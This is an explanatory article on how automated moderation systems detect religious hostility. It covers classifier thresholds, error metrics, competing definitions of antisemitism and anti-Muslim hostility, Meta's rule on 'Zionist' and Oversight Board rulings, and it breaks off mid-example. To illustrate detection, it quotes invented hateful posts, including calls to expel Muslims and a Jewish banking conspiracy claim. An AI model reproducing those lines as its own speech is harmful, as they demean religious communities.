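# Automated detection of religious hostility online: how political criticism, news reporting and community discussion get flagged as hate

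## What these systems do and the two ways they can be wrong

Automated detection of religious hostility is the use of software to find online posts that attack, demean or threaten people because they belong to a religious community, or because the writer thinks they do. It is part of content moderation, in which a platform decides what its users may post and how widely to show it. Widely used systems mostly look for hate speech in general, under policies that list religion with race, sex, disability and other traits. Much of the evidence on religious hostility therefore comes from tools and tests with a broader aim.

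People cannot read everything that is posted online. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or about 225,000 new hateful tweets a day in the eight languages it studied. The estimate is based on a sample of 540,000 tweets, labelled by trained native speakers and drawn from all 375 million public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. Reading such material also harms people. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes outsourced moderators with severe mental health problems who earn as little as $1.80 an hour. On almost all major platforms, a classifier now checks posts first. A classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category such as "hateful" or "not hateful". People mostly handle borderline cases, appeals and the labelling of training data,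 according to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026).

### Six posts to tell apart

Six short posts, all invented, give an idea of what such a program has to sort.

- The vermin post, an attack on believers: "Muslims are vermin. Drive them out of this town."
- The Taliban post, criticism of a government that acts in a religion's name: "The Taliban bar girls from school and call it Islam. Their government is a disgrace."
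- The hell post, criticism of a doctrine: "The Christian teaching of eternal hell is cruel, and no child should have to hear it."
- The gurdwara post, a news report that quotes an insult: "Police are looking for a man who shouted 'filthy Sikhs, go home' outside a gurdwara on Sunday." (A gurdwara is a Sikh house of worship.)
- The temple post, a member's complaint about their own community: "I'm Hindu and I'm sick of us. Our temple committee treats lower-caste Hindus like dirt."
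- The Zionist post, an attack on believers that names only a movement: "The Zionists on our street own the banks and buy the politicians. Keep your children away from them."

Only the vermin post and the Zionist post are hostile. The writer of the Zionist post never uses the word "Jew", but applies to a few neighbours the old accusation that Jews control banks and governments. The other four posts contain harsh words about a government, a teaching, a crime and a committee, and a moderator who removed any of them would silence a critic, a reporter or a believer.

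### From post to outcome

Suppose a local newspaper publishes the gurdwara post on a large platform. The platform sends the text to a classifier, sometimes with details such as its language and location. The classifier returns a score, usually from 0 to 1, for how strongly the text fits a category. Commercial services return a separate score for each kind of abuse they cover.

A text is flagged when its score is above a threshold that somebody has chosen. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025), a study of posts on the social network Mastodon, used a threshold of 0.5 for harmful content, which is common in research, and 0.8 as a stricter check. If the gurdwara post scored 0.6, it would count as harmful at the first threshold but not at the second.

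Platforms decide separately what to do with a flagged post. At Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a second system determines whether to delete it, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to human reviewers. Hartmann and colleagues also list age barriers, blocks in particular countries, temporary holds, warning labels and exclusion from recommendations. On Bluesky, a smaller social network, the moderation service attaches public labels to posts, and *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) lists separate labels for hiding a post, putting a warning on it and taking it down. A wrongly flagged news report may therefore stay online but lose most of its readers.

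Platforms use human moderators at different points in this process. Hartmann and colleagues describe several arrangements for Perspective API, a classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit offers to other websites. A moderator may read the posts with the score as a guide. A site may send only the posts near the threshold to a person and let software decide the rest. A blog with no staff may automatically delete whatever scores above the threshold, which Jigsaw advises against because the models make mistakes.

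At Meta, each reviewer works through a queue of posts. Reviewers sometimes receive extra notes on a word's history because the same slur can be hate speech from one person and self-empowerment from another, according to Meta's *How review teams work*. A user's complaint can also start a review, but a person may not see the reported post. If software can analyse the post, Meta lets the software act or take no action without a human reviewer.

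If the score stays below the threshold and nobody complains, the platform leaves the post up, which is correct for the gurdwara post but not for the vermin post.

### Three kinds of system

The simplest tool is a word list. Software compares each post with a list of forbidden terms and flags any match. According to the digital-rights group EFF, platforms used such keyword blacklists for years before the current wave of AI. Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* describes separate lists for different regions, since a word can be a slur in one country and harmless in another. Staff must collect at least 50 pieces of content containing a candidate word before they decide whether to list it, and they audit the lists every year. Meta allows a listed slur when the user is reporting it, condemning it, discussing it or applying it to themselves, but if the context is unclear, its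 reviewers lean towards treating the post as a violation. Meta sometimes removes posts even when the context is clear. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal of an Instagram post that discussed and condemned Arabic slurs for gay people.

A matching rule can do little on its own, as the six posts show. A rule that flags every post containing both a religious name and a word of contempt would catch the vermin post, but also the Taliban post ("Islam", "disgrace"), the hell post ("Christian", "cruel"), the gurdwara post ("Sikhs", "filthy") and the temple post ("Hindus", "dirt"). It would miss the Zionist post, which contains neither.

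Classifiers trained on labelled examples have been in use for moderation since around 2016, according to Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*. People first read example texts and label each one as hateful or not. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the program until its scores come close to those labels, and it can then score unlabelled posts. Because the classifier learns from whole texts, it can pick up combinations of words that a word list would miss. Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, points out that most such systems never train on the policy text itself, so inconsistencies arise between the rule and how people apply it to examples. Because the classifier learns only from the labels, a platform that changes its rule needs new labels and a new round of training.

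Perspective API is the best-known classifier of this type. It handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, and researchers relied on it heavily. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) covers 241 papers that involve it. Of these, 83 tested it or compared other systems against it, and 140 used it as a tool, for instance to measure abuse in online debate or to filter training text for language models. Its faults therefore spread well beyond comment sections. Jigsaw will switch it off on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites progress in AI and lower demand for a separate tool.

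Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, allow a third approach, in which the platform writes its policy in ordinary sentences and has the model judge a post by it. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the model receives an instruction, the policy and the content, and returns its reasoning, a label and the probability that the post violates the policy. That probability can be used like any other score. The sample input also has fields for the account's name, self-description, stated country and recent posts. These details could matter a good deal for the temple post, because judging it depends heavily on whether the writer really is a Hindu talking about fellow Hindus.

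This approach is attractive because a moderator can change the rule by editing a sentence. Neumann and colleagues name OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard as a model built for this use, but they doubt that models follow a written rule as closely as its text suggests, partly because the model developer's instructions take priority over the platform's. Small differences in wording also affect accuracy. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) reports tests of the same policies written in several styles. For the hate category, a version written as if for human annotators was around five percentage points more accurate than a more structured one.

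Many platforms will probably combine cheap tools with language models. Wisniak describes the plan as a stack, in which the cheap tools handle easy cases such as spam and pass difficult ones to a language model. Meta has been moving in this direction since 2025, when it began using language models to give some content a second check.

### Counting the errors

All three kinds of system can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a text that is not hostile but that the system flags as hostile. A false negative is a hostile text that it fails to flag. Take 100 invented posts, of which 10 are hostile:

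| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 6 | 4 (false negatives) | 10 |
| Not hostile | 9 (false positives) | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of examined texts that are hostile, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Recall is the share of hostile texts that the system flags, 6 of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are hostile, 6 of 15, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of non-hostile texts that the system flags, 9 of 90, or 10%.

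The last two are easy to confuse. In this example, 9 of the 15 flags are wrong even though the false positive rate is only 10%, because that rate is a share of all harmless posts, while precision is a share of all flagged posts. Ordinary users need the false positive rate to know how likely the system is to flag a harmless post, and reviewers need precision to know how much of the queue will turn out to be real hostility.

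The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the table this gives 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.48. The F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. A system that flagged all 100 posts would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 10% and its F1 score only 0.18. Accuracy, the share of all posts that the system sorts correctly, can be high even if the system finds no hateful posts. The system in the table is 87% accurate, while one that flagged nothing would be 90% accurate.

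Real prevalence is far lower than in the table. Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, so a random hundred would usually contain none. When hateful tweets are this rare, even a small false positive rate can produce many more false flags than correct ones. Researchers often test on collections with a much higher share of hateful posts; the ones Hartmann and colleagues used were half hateful. Precision in such a test will be much higher than on a live feed. On their representative sample, Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall.

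The rows in a table like this one depend on human judgement about which posts are hostile, and in the Twitter study even trained annotators agreed only moderately. The totals also do not show who is affected by the errors. If all nine false positives were posts by Sikhs about Sikh life, the overall rate would still be 10%. Hartmann and colleagues therefore calculate the rates separately for each group.

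### Who pays for each error

False negatives leave people to face hostility or avoid it by keeping quiet. Tonneau and colleagues found that only 20.4% of the hateful tweets from the day they sampled were gone five months later, and they estimate that a typical user with a chronological feed would see a hateful tweet about every two days. The *State of Antisemitism in America 2025 Report* covers a survey of 1,222 Jewish adults for the American Jewish Committee (AJC), an advocacy group. In the previous twelve months, 71% had seen or heard antisemitic content online and 19% had been the target of it there. And 39% had avoided posting anything that would identify them as Jews or reveal their views on Jewish issues. The survey cannot show how much of this avoidance was due to posts that moderators missed, because there were also violent attacks on Jews in the United States that year.

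False positives silence people more directly. In the autumn of 2026, Meta's platforms restricted the campaign of Brazil's President Lula, the American protest coalition No Kings and a candidate for the US Senate in Florida, and each time the company blamed errors in its systems, as Wallace reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (2026). These cases do not appear to have involved hate speech, but they show automation restricting lawful political speech in an election season, when a correction that comes a week late may do little good. In a 2025 joint declaration quoted by EFF, free-expression officials from the United Nations and three regional bodies warned that AI moderation "can lead to over-removal, discrimination and censorship".

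Both errors can harm the same community. Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services and found that all of them missed much of the hate that people express indirectly, without slurs. The services also flagged too much harmless content about Jews and Muslims, and too much counter-speech, in which people answer or condemn hostility and often repeat its words. A platform could well leave the Zionist post up but remove a Jewish user's reply that quotes it.

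## Hostility to believers, criticism of a religion and criticism of a government

Harsh words about a religion can target the people who belong to it, its doctrine, its institutions, or a state or political movement that acts in its name. Only attacks on the people are religious hostility, and the vermin post is one. The hell post attacks a doctrine, the temple post attacks the committee that runs a temple, and the Taliban post attacks a government.

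Large platforms make a similar distinction. Meta's current policy, *Hateful conduct*, covers direct attacks on people "rather than concepts or institutions", so a user may call a religion absurd but may not call its followers vermin. The protected characteristics include religious affiliation and caste.

The trouble is that people often name one target and mean another, as in these invented posts:

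| Post | What it names | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| "The Zionists on our street own the banks and buy the politicians." | A movement | People |
| "Khalistanis drive every taxi in this city. Send them home." | A movement | People |
| "Islam is a disease, and this town needs a cure." | A doctrine | People |
| "Shut every synagogue before they ruin the country." | Institutions | People |
| "Christians are wrong about hell." | People | A doctrine |
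| "The Americans bombed the hospital." | People | A state |

(Khalistan is the independent state that some Sikh separatists want.)

Asking what would satisfy the writer often helps to classify a post. The writer of the Taliban post would have much less to complain about if the Taliban reopened the girls' schools, but the accuser in the Zionist post would still think the neighbours owned the banks even if they changed their politics. Another useful question is whether the accusation fits the thing it names. A town can be "cured" of Islam only if its Muslims leave, so that wording targets people even though it names a religion. Both questions require some knowledge of the world and are hard to answer for a very short post. "I hate Islam" could come from a former believer whose family disowned her, or from a man who has just broken a mosque's windows.

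### Three definitions of antisemitism

The debate over how to distinguish hostility to a people from criticism of a state is most developed in the case of Jews and Israel. About half of the world's Jews live in Israel, and attacks on Jews and criticism of the state often use the same words. Three texts are meant to help distinguish the two.

The best known is the working definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, which adopted it in Bucharest in May 2016. As set out in IHRA's *Working Definitions & Charters* (2016), antisemitism is "a certain perception of Jews" that can take the form of hatred. That sentence decides very few cases, and users of the definition rely mostly on the eleven examples that follow it. Some concern Jews directly, such as Holocaust denial and the myth that Jews control banks and governments. Others concern Israel:

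- denying the Jewish people their right to self-determination, for instance by claiming that the existence of a State of Israel is "a racist endeavor"
- expecting behaviour of Israel that nobody demands of other democracies
- comparing current Israeli policy to that of the Nazis
- holding Jews collectively responsible for what Israel does

Under the IHRA definition, the examples "could" be antisemitic, depending on the overall context, and criticism of Israel similar to that made of any other country is not antisemitic. The definition is not legally binding, but 43 UN member states have adopted or endorsed it. IHRA recommends using it for online moderation and training AI tools.

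A group of scholars wrote the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism (2021) because they found the IHRA text unclear. The declaration had 210 signatories at first and now has more than 400. It defines antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews", or against Jewish institutions as Jewish. Ten of its 15 guidelines deal with Israel and Palestine: five describe speech that is antisemitic "on the face of it" and five describe speech that is not. The IHRA text has only one sentence comparable to the second group, on criticism of Israel. The signatories do not want the declaration used as part of a hate speech code, so a platform that adopted it as a rule would be going against their wishes.

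An American task force published the third text, the Nexus Project's *The Nexus Document*, in February 2021 and revised it in June 2024. Its core definition covers anti-Jewish beliefs, attitudes and actions, as well as "systemic conditions" that keep Jews from taking part in society as equals. On Israel, it is closer to the Jerusalem text than to IHRA's, but it keeps more of IHRA's concerns in a qualified form. One of these is double standards. According to The Forward's *New antisemitism definition does not include most criticism of Israel or Zionism*, Nexus treats holding Israel to a special standard as antisemitic when this is done "solely because it is a Jewish state".

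Here is how the three texts apply to four statements. "Yes" means antisemitic, and every verdict can change with the context.

| Statement | IHRA | Jerusalem Declaration | Nexus Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Israel's blockade of Gaza is a crime." | No, if it resembles criticism of other countries | No, not in itself | No, even if harsh |
| "Israel is an apartheid state." | Disputed: it may be ordinary criticism or a claim that Israel's existence is racist | No, not in itself | No, not in itself |
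| "Israel should not exist as a Jewish state." | It could be, as a denial of self-determination | No, if Jews there would have full equality | Only if it denies Jews, because they are Jews, self-determination, safety or equal rights |
| "Jews in London must answer for what Israel does." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Zionist post would also count as antisemitic under all three texts, since each treats the claim that Jews secretly own the banks as a standard case, and the Jerusalem guidelines explicitly include coded versions. Much hostility to Jews is therefore not in dispute. Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, based their test on these agreed cases and left out incidents labelled only for hostility to Israel.

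Moderators can use the IHRA text to reach two different verdicts on the apartheid statement. None of IHRA's examples mentions apartheid. A moderator who takes the word to describe how Israel governs Palestinians will apply the sentence that permits criticism, while one who takes it to mean that the whole state is a racist project will apply the example on self-determination. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025), which gave language models the IHRA text as their policy, notes that some readers see these two passages as contradictory.

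The two texts disagree more openly about comparisons between Israel and Nazi Germany. IHRA lists them among its possible examples of antisemitism. The Jerusalem Declaration permits comparisons with "other historical cases" and names settler-colonialism and apartheid. The Algemeiner's *Why the Flawed 'Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism' Risks Setting Back Efforts* (2021) objects that this removes IHRA's warning about Nazi comparisons. The declaration still condemns using classic antisemitic images against Israel, so a cartoon of an Israeli prime minister drinking children's blood would be antisemitic under either text.

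The Jerusalem Declaration also treats the speaker's identity as relevant. Its signatories point out that hostility to Israel could come from hatred of Jews, from anger at a human rights violation, or from a Palestinian's experience at the hands of the state. A classifier that receives only the text of a post cannot take the speaker's identity into account.

### Whether denying Israel's legitimacy is hostile to Jews

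The statement that Israel should not exist as a Jewish state divides the three texts most sharply. IHRA's examples on self-determination and double standards suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Jews are a people, and every people has a right to self-determination.
2. Jews exercise that right through Israel, so whoever denies Israel's legitimacy denies them the right.
3. The people who deny this right to Jews grant it to others.
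4. To deny one people a right that others have is hostility to its members.

If all four are true, denying Israel's legitimacy is hostility to Jews. Each of them has serious critics.

Someone can accept that Jews are a people and still think that no people has a right to a state of its own. The *Nexus White Paper* (Back, Beller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who opposes Zionism because they oppose all nationalism. It adds that some Jews oppose a Jewish state for ethical or religious reasons. The reply is that a general principle excuses only people who apply it to every case. A person who rejects a Jewish nation-state because nation-states are wrong, but calls for a Palestinian one, is not applying the principle. The white paper takes the same view of anyone who would deny self-determination only to Jews.

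Whether the right depends on the state is also open to question. The Jerusalem signatories hold that the country's Jewish inhabitants have the right to live and flourish as Jews, whatever its constitution or name. They think a person can propose a binational state, a federation or a single democracy without hostility to Jews, as long as everyone there would have full equality. Their critics consider this a loophole. The Algemeiner's *Yet Another Attempt to Sanitize Anti-Zionism* charges that the declaration's true purpose is to let people advocate the elimination of the Jewish state without being called antisemites.

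A better reply for defenders of Israel is to ask what would protect Jews in a shared state if its guarantees of equality failed. Back and colleagues recount that Jews in many European and Middle Eastern countries suffered persecution in the 20th century, culminating in the murder of six million, and that this led most Jews to embrace Israel and Zionism. The concern for safety is a strong reason to oppose a shared state, but people who favour one are not necessarily hostile to Jews, because they may sincerely expect the guarantees to hold.

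The claim about double standards is the weakest of the four, because it depends on a speaker's other opinions, which vary between speakers. People can have good reasons to talk about Israel more than about other countries. The Nexus text mentions the $4 billion that Israel receives in American aid, and a Palestinian in exile has an obvious personal reason. The reply is that such reasons explain extra attention but do not justify a different standard. A speaker who thinks that Pakistan, founded as a homeland for Muslims, is legitimate but that a Jewish state can never be should be able to explain the difference. There may be one, for instance in how each state treats minorities or in who lived on the land before, and the argument is then about politics again.

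The final step in the argument is to treat the denial of a right as hostility. A Palestinian whose family lost its home in 1948 has a grievance against the state, and would have that grievance whatever the religion of its founders. Back and colleagues argue, however, that people can behave in antisemitic ways without any prejudice against Jews, so a speaker's innocent motive does not rule out antisemitism. They cite a survey by the Institute for Jewish Policy Research in which almost 80% of respondents had felt, at least occasionally, that non-Jews blamed them for the acts of the Israeli government. But the survey measured collective blame, which all three texts condemn, and it is much weaker evidence about the effect of arguments over statehood.

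So the argument works against a speaker who would deny a state only to Jews, or who would leave Israeli Jews without safety or equal rights, but not against someone who rejects every ethnic or religious state and wants equal rights for all who live there. Both could post the same sentence, and neither a moderator nor a classifier could tell from that sentence which one wrote it.

### Islam and Muslims

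Definitions of Islamophobia have faced the opposite complaint, that they protect a doctrine as well as its believers. The term's history gives this complaint some basis. The Runnymede Trust, a British think tank on race, brought the word to wide attention in 1997. According to *Islamophobia Defined* (Khan-Ruf, 2018), the trust used it as shorthand for dread or hatred of Islam, and derived fear or dislike of Muslims from that. This wording makes dread of the religion itself part of the definition.

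In November 2018 the UK's All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) on British Muslims defined Islamophobia as "a type of racism that targets expressions of Muslimness or perceived Muslimness". The Green Party's *APPG Definition of Islamophobia* (2025) explains that such groups are informal and have no official status in Parliament. The group modelled its framework on IHRA's, with a short definition and a list of examples. In The Independent's *Islamophobia is a form of racism*, it insisted that the aim was to protect people from discrimination, not a religion from criticism.

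*Defining Islamophobia* (2018), by the centre-right think tank Policy Exchange, objects that hostility to Islam cannot be racism because Islam is a belief system that most of its followers have actively chosen. But attackers go by skin colour, a name or a headscarf rather than by what their victims believe, and some of their victims are Sikhs or Hindus. This answers the point about race well, though it does less to settle what "expressions of Muslimness" are. A headscarf is surely one, and perhaps so is reverence for Muhammad, in which case a cartoon that mocks him might count as racism.

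The Labour Party backed away from the 2018 wording after it won the 2024 election and later shelved it, according to Hyphen's *Can the UK really define Islamophobia without using the word Islamophobia?* (2025). In February 2025 the government appointed a working group to write a new definition by the end of August, but the group missed that deadline. Renton (2025), in *Why is it that the UK government can't define Islamophobia*, blames a summer campaign by the Conservative MP Nick Timothy and allied groups, who argued that any definition would stifle criticism of Islam. The working group's October draft replaced "Islamophobia" with "anti-Muslim hostility".

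The change of name satisfied few of the critics. Jenkins and Gilligan (2026), in *A False Compromise*, called the new term as bad as the old one and possibly worse. The Muslim advocacy group MEND, in *Defining Islamophobia* (2026), thought it too narrow, because "hostility" suggests individual insults and attacks and leaves out wider discrimination.

The government published its final text on 9 March 2026. Under the UK government's *A Definition of Anti-Muslim Hostility*, which applies to England and does not change the law, three things count:

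- intentionally committing, assisting or encouraging crimes against Muslims because of their religion, or against people whom the offender takes for Muslims
- stereotyping Muslims as a group with fixed negative characteristics, with the intention of encouraging hatred against them
- unlawful discrimination intended to disadvantage Muslims in public and economic life

The accompanying text addresses the complaint about doctrine by stating that people remain free to criticise Islam, to ridicule or insult it, and to criticise how individual Muslims practise it. The communities secretary, Steve Reed, told the House of Commons that there was "absolutely no question of blasphemy laws by the back door", as Cranmer (2026) reports in *Tackling hate and discrimination*. The government was still using the definition in late August, when it released *FOI request* (2026), which concerns whether one public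 body had adopted it.

Meer (2026), in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, objects that the new definition depends on intent, which makes it narrower than both IHRA's and the 2018 wording. This makes a large difference to moderation. The vermin post would still qualify, because a call to drive Muslims out of town leaves little doubt about its author's purpose. "You can't trust a Muslim with money" is less certain. Most platform rules would treat this sweeping insult to believers as hostile. Under the British text, someone would first have to decide that the writer wanted to spread hatred and was not just repeating a prejudice, which a classifier could only estimate from the wording.

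### Hindu nationalism and clergy who govern

In India, the political movement that claims to speak for Hinduism has its own name, Hindutva. It holds that India is in essence a Hindu nation. V. D. Savarkar, who set out the idea in a 1923 book, distinguished Hindutva from Hinduism as a religion. The Bharatiya Janata Party of Narendra Modi, prime minister since 2014, has long embraced it. "Hindutva is turning India's Muslims into second-class citizens" is political criticism, even though it may anger Hindu nationalists.

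A system that treats every harsh post about Hindutva as an attack on Hindus would protect a governing party from its critics, including the many Hindus who vote against it. But if it treated all such posts as politics, it would miss the writer who calls the family at the corner shop "Hindutva scum" and tells them to go back to India, without knowing anything about their views. Writers can use "Khalistani" to hide hostility to Sikhs in the same way. Like "Zionist", these terms are fair when applied to a movement's supporters, but they can disguise religious hostility when a writer applies them to people whose only known connection with the movement is their religion.

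The Hindu American Foundation, an advocacy group, uses a working definition of "Hinduphobia" that covers derogatory attitudes to Hinduism as well as to Hindus. This definition is open to the objection Policy Exchange raised about Islam. It could cover the temple post, although the post's author is a Hindu who wants lower-caste worshippers treated decently. It could also cover the work of reformers who trace caste discrimination to scripture.

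Where clergy hold office, the name of an institution does not show whether its critics are objecting to a religion or a government. Iran's 1979 constitution gives the highest post in the state to an Islamic jurist, who commands the armed forces and appoints the head of the judiciary. An attack on "the ayatollahs" is therefore an attack on both religious leaders and a government. The law that requires women to cover their hair is likewise both a religious rule and an act of state. An Iranian woman who calls it barbaric is criticising both, but she is not attacking Muslims and may well be one herself.

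Violent slogans make it harder to tell political criticism from religious hostility. In 2023 the Oversight Board overturned Meta's removal of a post with the Persian slogan "marg bar Khamenei", aimed at the man who was then Iran's supreme leader. The slogan literally means "death to Khamenei", but protesters commonly use it to mean "down with Khamenei". A tool that flagged any religious figure's name next to a word for death would flag every use of it. People also use terms associated with Iranian politics to abuse someone they assume is Muslim, for example by shouting "ayatollah" at a bearded shopkeeper in Manchester.

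### How Meta made a rule about the word "Zionist"

A platform needs a rule that thousands of reviewers and a classifier can apply to each post in seconds. Meta's treatment of "Zionist" shows how a platform turns a contested concept into such a rule.

Meta's *Update from the Policy Forum on our approach to 'Zionist'* (2024) explains that the company would remove a post calling the people of some religion stupid but allow one that said the same about supporters of a political movement. Zionism is a political movement, so Meta allows such insults against Zionists by default. The exception is when a word is used as a proxy, meaning that people commonly understand it to refer to a protected group without naming it. Meta then treats the post as if it had named the group.

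For years Meta treated "Zionist" as a proxy for Jews or Israelis only when a post compared Zionists to rats or when the context made that meaning clear, as in a post that mentions Jews celebrating Passover and then says "I hate those Zionists". Even this rule was controversial, and a Facebook moderator told The Intercept (2021) that in practice it "leaves very little wiggle room for criticism of Zionism".

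Meta reopened the question and consulted 145 outside experts and organisations, who disagreed sharply. Supporters of a wider rule argued that hostile users often escaped detection by writing "Zionist" instead of "Jew", according to Jewish Insider (2024). Amnesty International UK's *Global* warned that a blanket ban on criticism of "Zionists" would disproportionately restrict free expression.

The rule that Meta announced in July 2024 is narrower than a ban. It applies to posts that attack "Zionists" and are not explicitly about the political movement, and it covers five kinds of attack:

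- claims that they run the world or control the media
- comparisons to pigs, filth or vermin
- calls for physical harm
- denials of their existence
- mockery for having a disease

The rule covers accusations that, in Meta's judgement, tend to come from people who use "Zionists" to mean Jews or Israelis. It treats the accusation itself as evidence of whom the writer is targeting, so moderators don't have to establish what each writer meant by the word. This is similar to checking whether a charge fits the thing named. The rule catches the Zionist post but leaves up "Zionists should be ashamed of what is happening in Gaza".

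The method will also make predictable mistakes. A Palestinian who calls the soldiers at a checkpoint "Zionist pigs" is insulting an army in language that platforms generally tolerate when the target is a political party, but the post may look like a dehumanising attack on Jews. Hostile posts outside the five categories, such as "No Zionists in our school" written about the only Jewish family there, will stay up unless something else in them shows that "Zionist" means "Jew". Meta admits that its tools and reviewers often have limited context.

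### Criminal accusations

Meta did not decide whether to allow the common sentence "Zionists are war criminals." Its policy forbids comparing a protected group to criminals, but people also use a nation's name to mean its government or army. Meta asked the Oversight Board for guidance and sent it three posts about nationalities. The Board responded with *Criminal Allegations Based on Nationality* (2024).

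Meta's hostile speech classifier flagged three posts that accused national groups of crimes, and Meta eventually removed them all. The first, in Arabic, called Russians and Americans criminals and said that the Americans were more honourable because they admitted it. The second, in a discussion of a video about the war in Gaza, read "Genocide … all Israelis are criminals". The third said that all Indians were rapists. The Oversight Board restored the first because a comparison between two great powers most plausibly concerned their policies. A majority kept the other two down because "all Israelis" and "all Indians" referred to people and nothing in the posts suggested criticism of a government. A minority thought removal went further than necessary.

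The Board then suggested signals that would work at scale. An accusation probably concerns a state if it names soldiers, police or officials, or if the crime is one that states typically commit, such as an atrocity or a grave violation of human rights. The word "all" suggests that it does not. These signals are simple enough for software to use, but they can conflict, as they did in the Board's own case. The post about Israelis opened with genocide, one of the clearest examples of a state crime, but the majority gave more weight to the word "all".

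None of the three posts contained the word "Zionist", so the original question has no direct answer. The Board's proposed exception would probably allow "Zionists are war criminals", because war crimes are among the crimes that imply state involvement. Meta agreed in November, in a reply also titled *Criminal Allegations Based on Nationality* (2024), that its policy should draw the distinction more clearly, but promised only to assess whether such an exception was feasible.

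### "From the River to the Sea"

A few weeks before that ruling, the Board had decided a case about "From the river to the sea", a phrase with no named target. It refers to the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean, which includes all of Israel and the Palestinian territories it occupies. The Oversight Board's *Posts That Include "From the River to the Sea"* (2024) concerns three Facebook posts from November 2023. One was a comment with the phrase as a hashtag, next to "#DefundIsrael" and hearts in the colours of the Palestinian flag. Another, with about 8 million views, was an image of watermelon slices that spelled the phrase. The third was a statement by a Canadian community group that condemned "Zionist Israeli occupiers" and declared solidarity with Palestinian Muslims, Christians and anti-Zionist Jews.

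Users who reported the posts called the phrase antisemitic and a call for genocide. Support for this reading includes the 2017 Hamas charter, which uses the phrase, and a US House of Representatives resolution condemning it, which passed by 377 votes to 44. Others understand the phrase as a demand for equal rights, a single state for both peoples or an end to the occupation. The phrase is older than Hamas, and the 1977 platform of Israel's Likud party included a version of it, which said there would be only Israeli sovereignty between the sea and the Jordan. The Jerusalem Declaration says that supporting full equality "between the river and the sea" is not antisemitic.

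The Board unanimously decided to leave the three posts up because each showed solidarity with Palestinians and none called for violence, excluded anyone or praised Hamas. Members disagreed about how to treat the phrase when a post doesn't make its meaning clear. The majority held that the phrase has several meanings and so cannot break the rules by itself. A minority argued that, after the attacks of 7 October 2023, Meta should presume the phrase glorifies Hamas and remove it unless the post clearly shows otherwise.

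The choice of presumption determines which errors a platform makes. Experts working for the Board counted 82,082 uses of the English phrase on Facebook in the six months after the attacks, up from 1,400 in the six months before. They found none that explicitly called for the death of Jews. Meta's staff also checked posts under the related hashtags and found only a handful of violations, none of them because of the phrase. On these figures, the minority's presumption would have put a large amount of political speech at risk. However, the experts' tool covered only large public pages, groups and accounts, and it excluded posts Meta had already deleted, which is where the worst ones would have been. A search for explicit calls would also miss anyone who posted the phrase alone and meant it as a threat.

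The majority also ruled that Meta should not use the phrase even as a signal to send a post for review. This excludes the simplest form of automation, a keyword match followed by a human check. Meta must then find hostile uses through other words in the post or through complaints, and in these cases complaints did not reliably reach a person. Meta's systems closed the reports on the comment and on the Canadian statement without human review. They also closed every appeal without human review, including those about the watermelon image, which 937 users had reported. The Board considered the outcome right each time, but a standard that depends on context works poorly when no one examines that context.

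In January 2025 Meta rewrote its hate speech policy and renamed it "hateful conduct". The new policy significantly broadened what users may post, according to Open Terms Archive's *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, but it kept the distinction between people and concepts. Meta also declined the Oversight Board's recommendation from the river case to track how much content attacks people for each protected characteristic, for example how much is antisemitic or Islamophobic. It cited limits on resources and capacity, according to a later Board decision. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the rule on "Zionist" has reduced hostility to Jews on Meta's platforms, or how much criticism of Israel it has removed.

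## Why naming a religious community can raise the score

A classifier trained on labelled posts can learn to treat a community's name as a sign of hostility. It then gives "Muslims are welcome at the library" a much higher score than "Everyone is welcome at the library", although both are friendly. Researchers call words that name a group, such as "Muslim", "Jew" or "Hindu", identity terms. A classifier that relies on them too heavily will flag harmless talk about a religion and miss attacks on its members that don't use these terms.

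### How a name becomes a warning sign

People who attack Muslims usually have to name them, while people writing about football or the weather, Muslim or not, have no reason to. Training posts that contain the word "Muslims" are therefore hostile far more often than those that don't.

Suppose people have labelled 1,000 invented training posts, 100 as hostile and 900 as harmless, and four words occur in them as follows:

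| Word | Hostile posts with the word (of 100) | Harmless posts with the word (of 900) | Share hostile | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Muslims" | 30 | 10 | 75% | 27 |
| "vermin" | 8 | 2 | 80% | 36 |
| "library" | 1 | 27 | 4% | 1/3 |
| "banks" | 2 | 18 | 10% | 1 |

A word's factor is the share of hostile posts that contain it divided by the share of harmless posts that do. "Muslims" occurs in 30% of the hostile posts and about 1.1% of the harmless ones, so its factor is 27.

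A very simple classifier, called naive Bayes, works directly with these numbers. It starts from the odds that any post is hostile, here 100 to 900, or 1 to 9, and multiplies them by the factor for each word it finds. If it ignores all words outside the table, it gives these results:

- "Muslims are vermin": 1/9 × 27 × 36 = 108, or a probability of 99%
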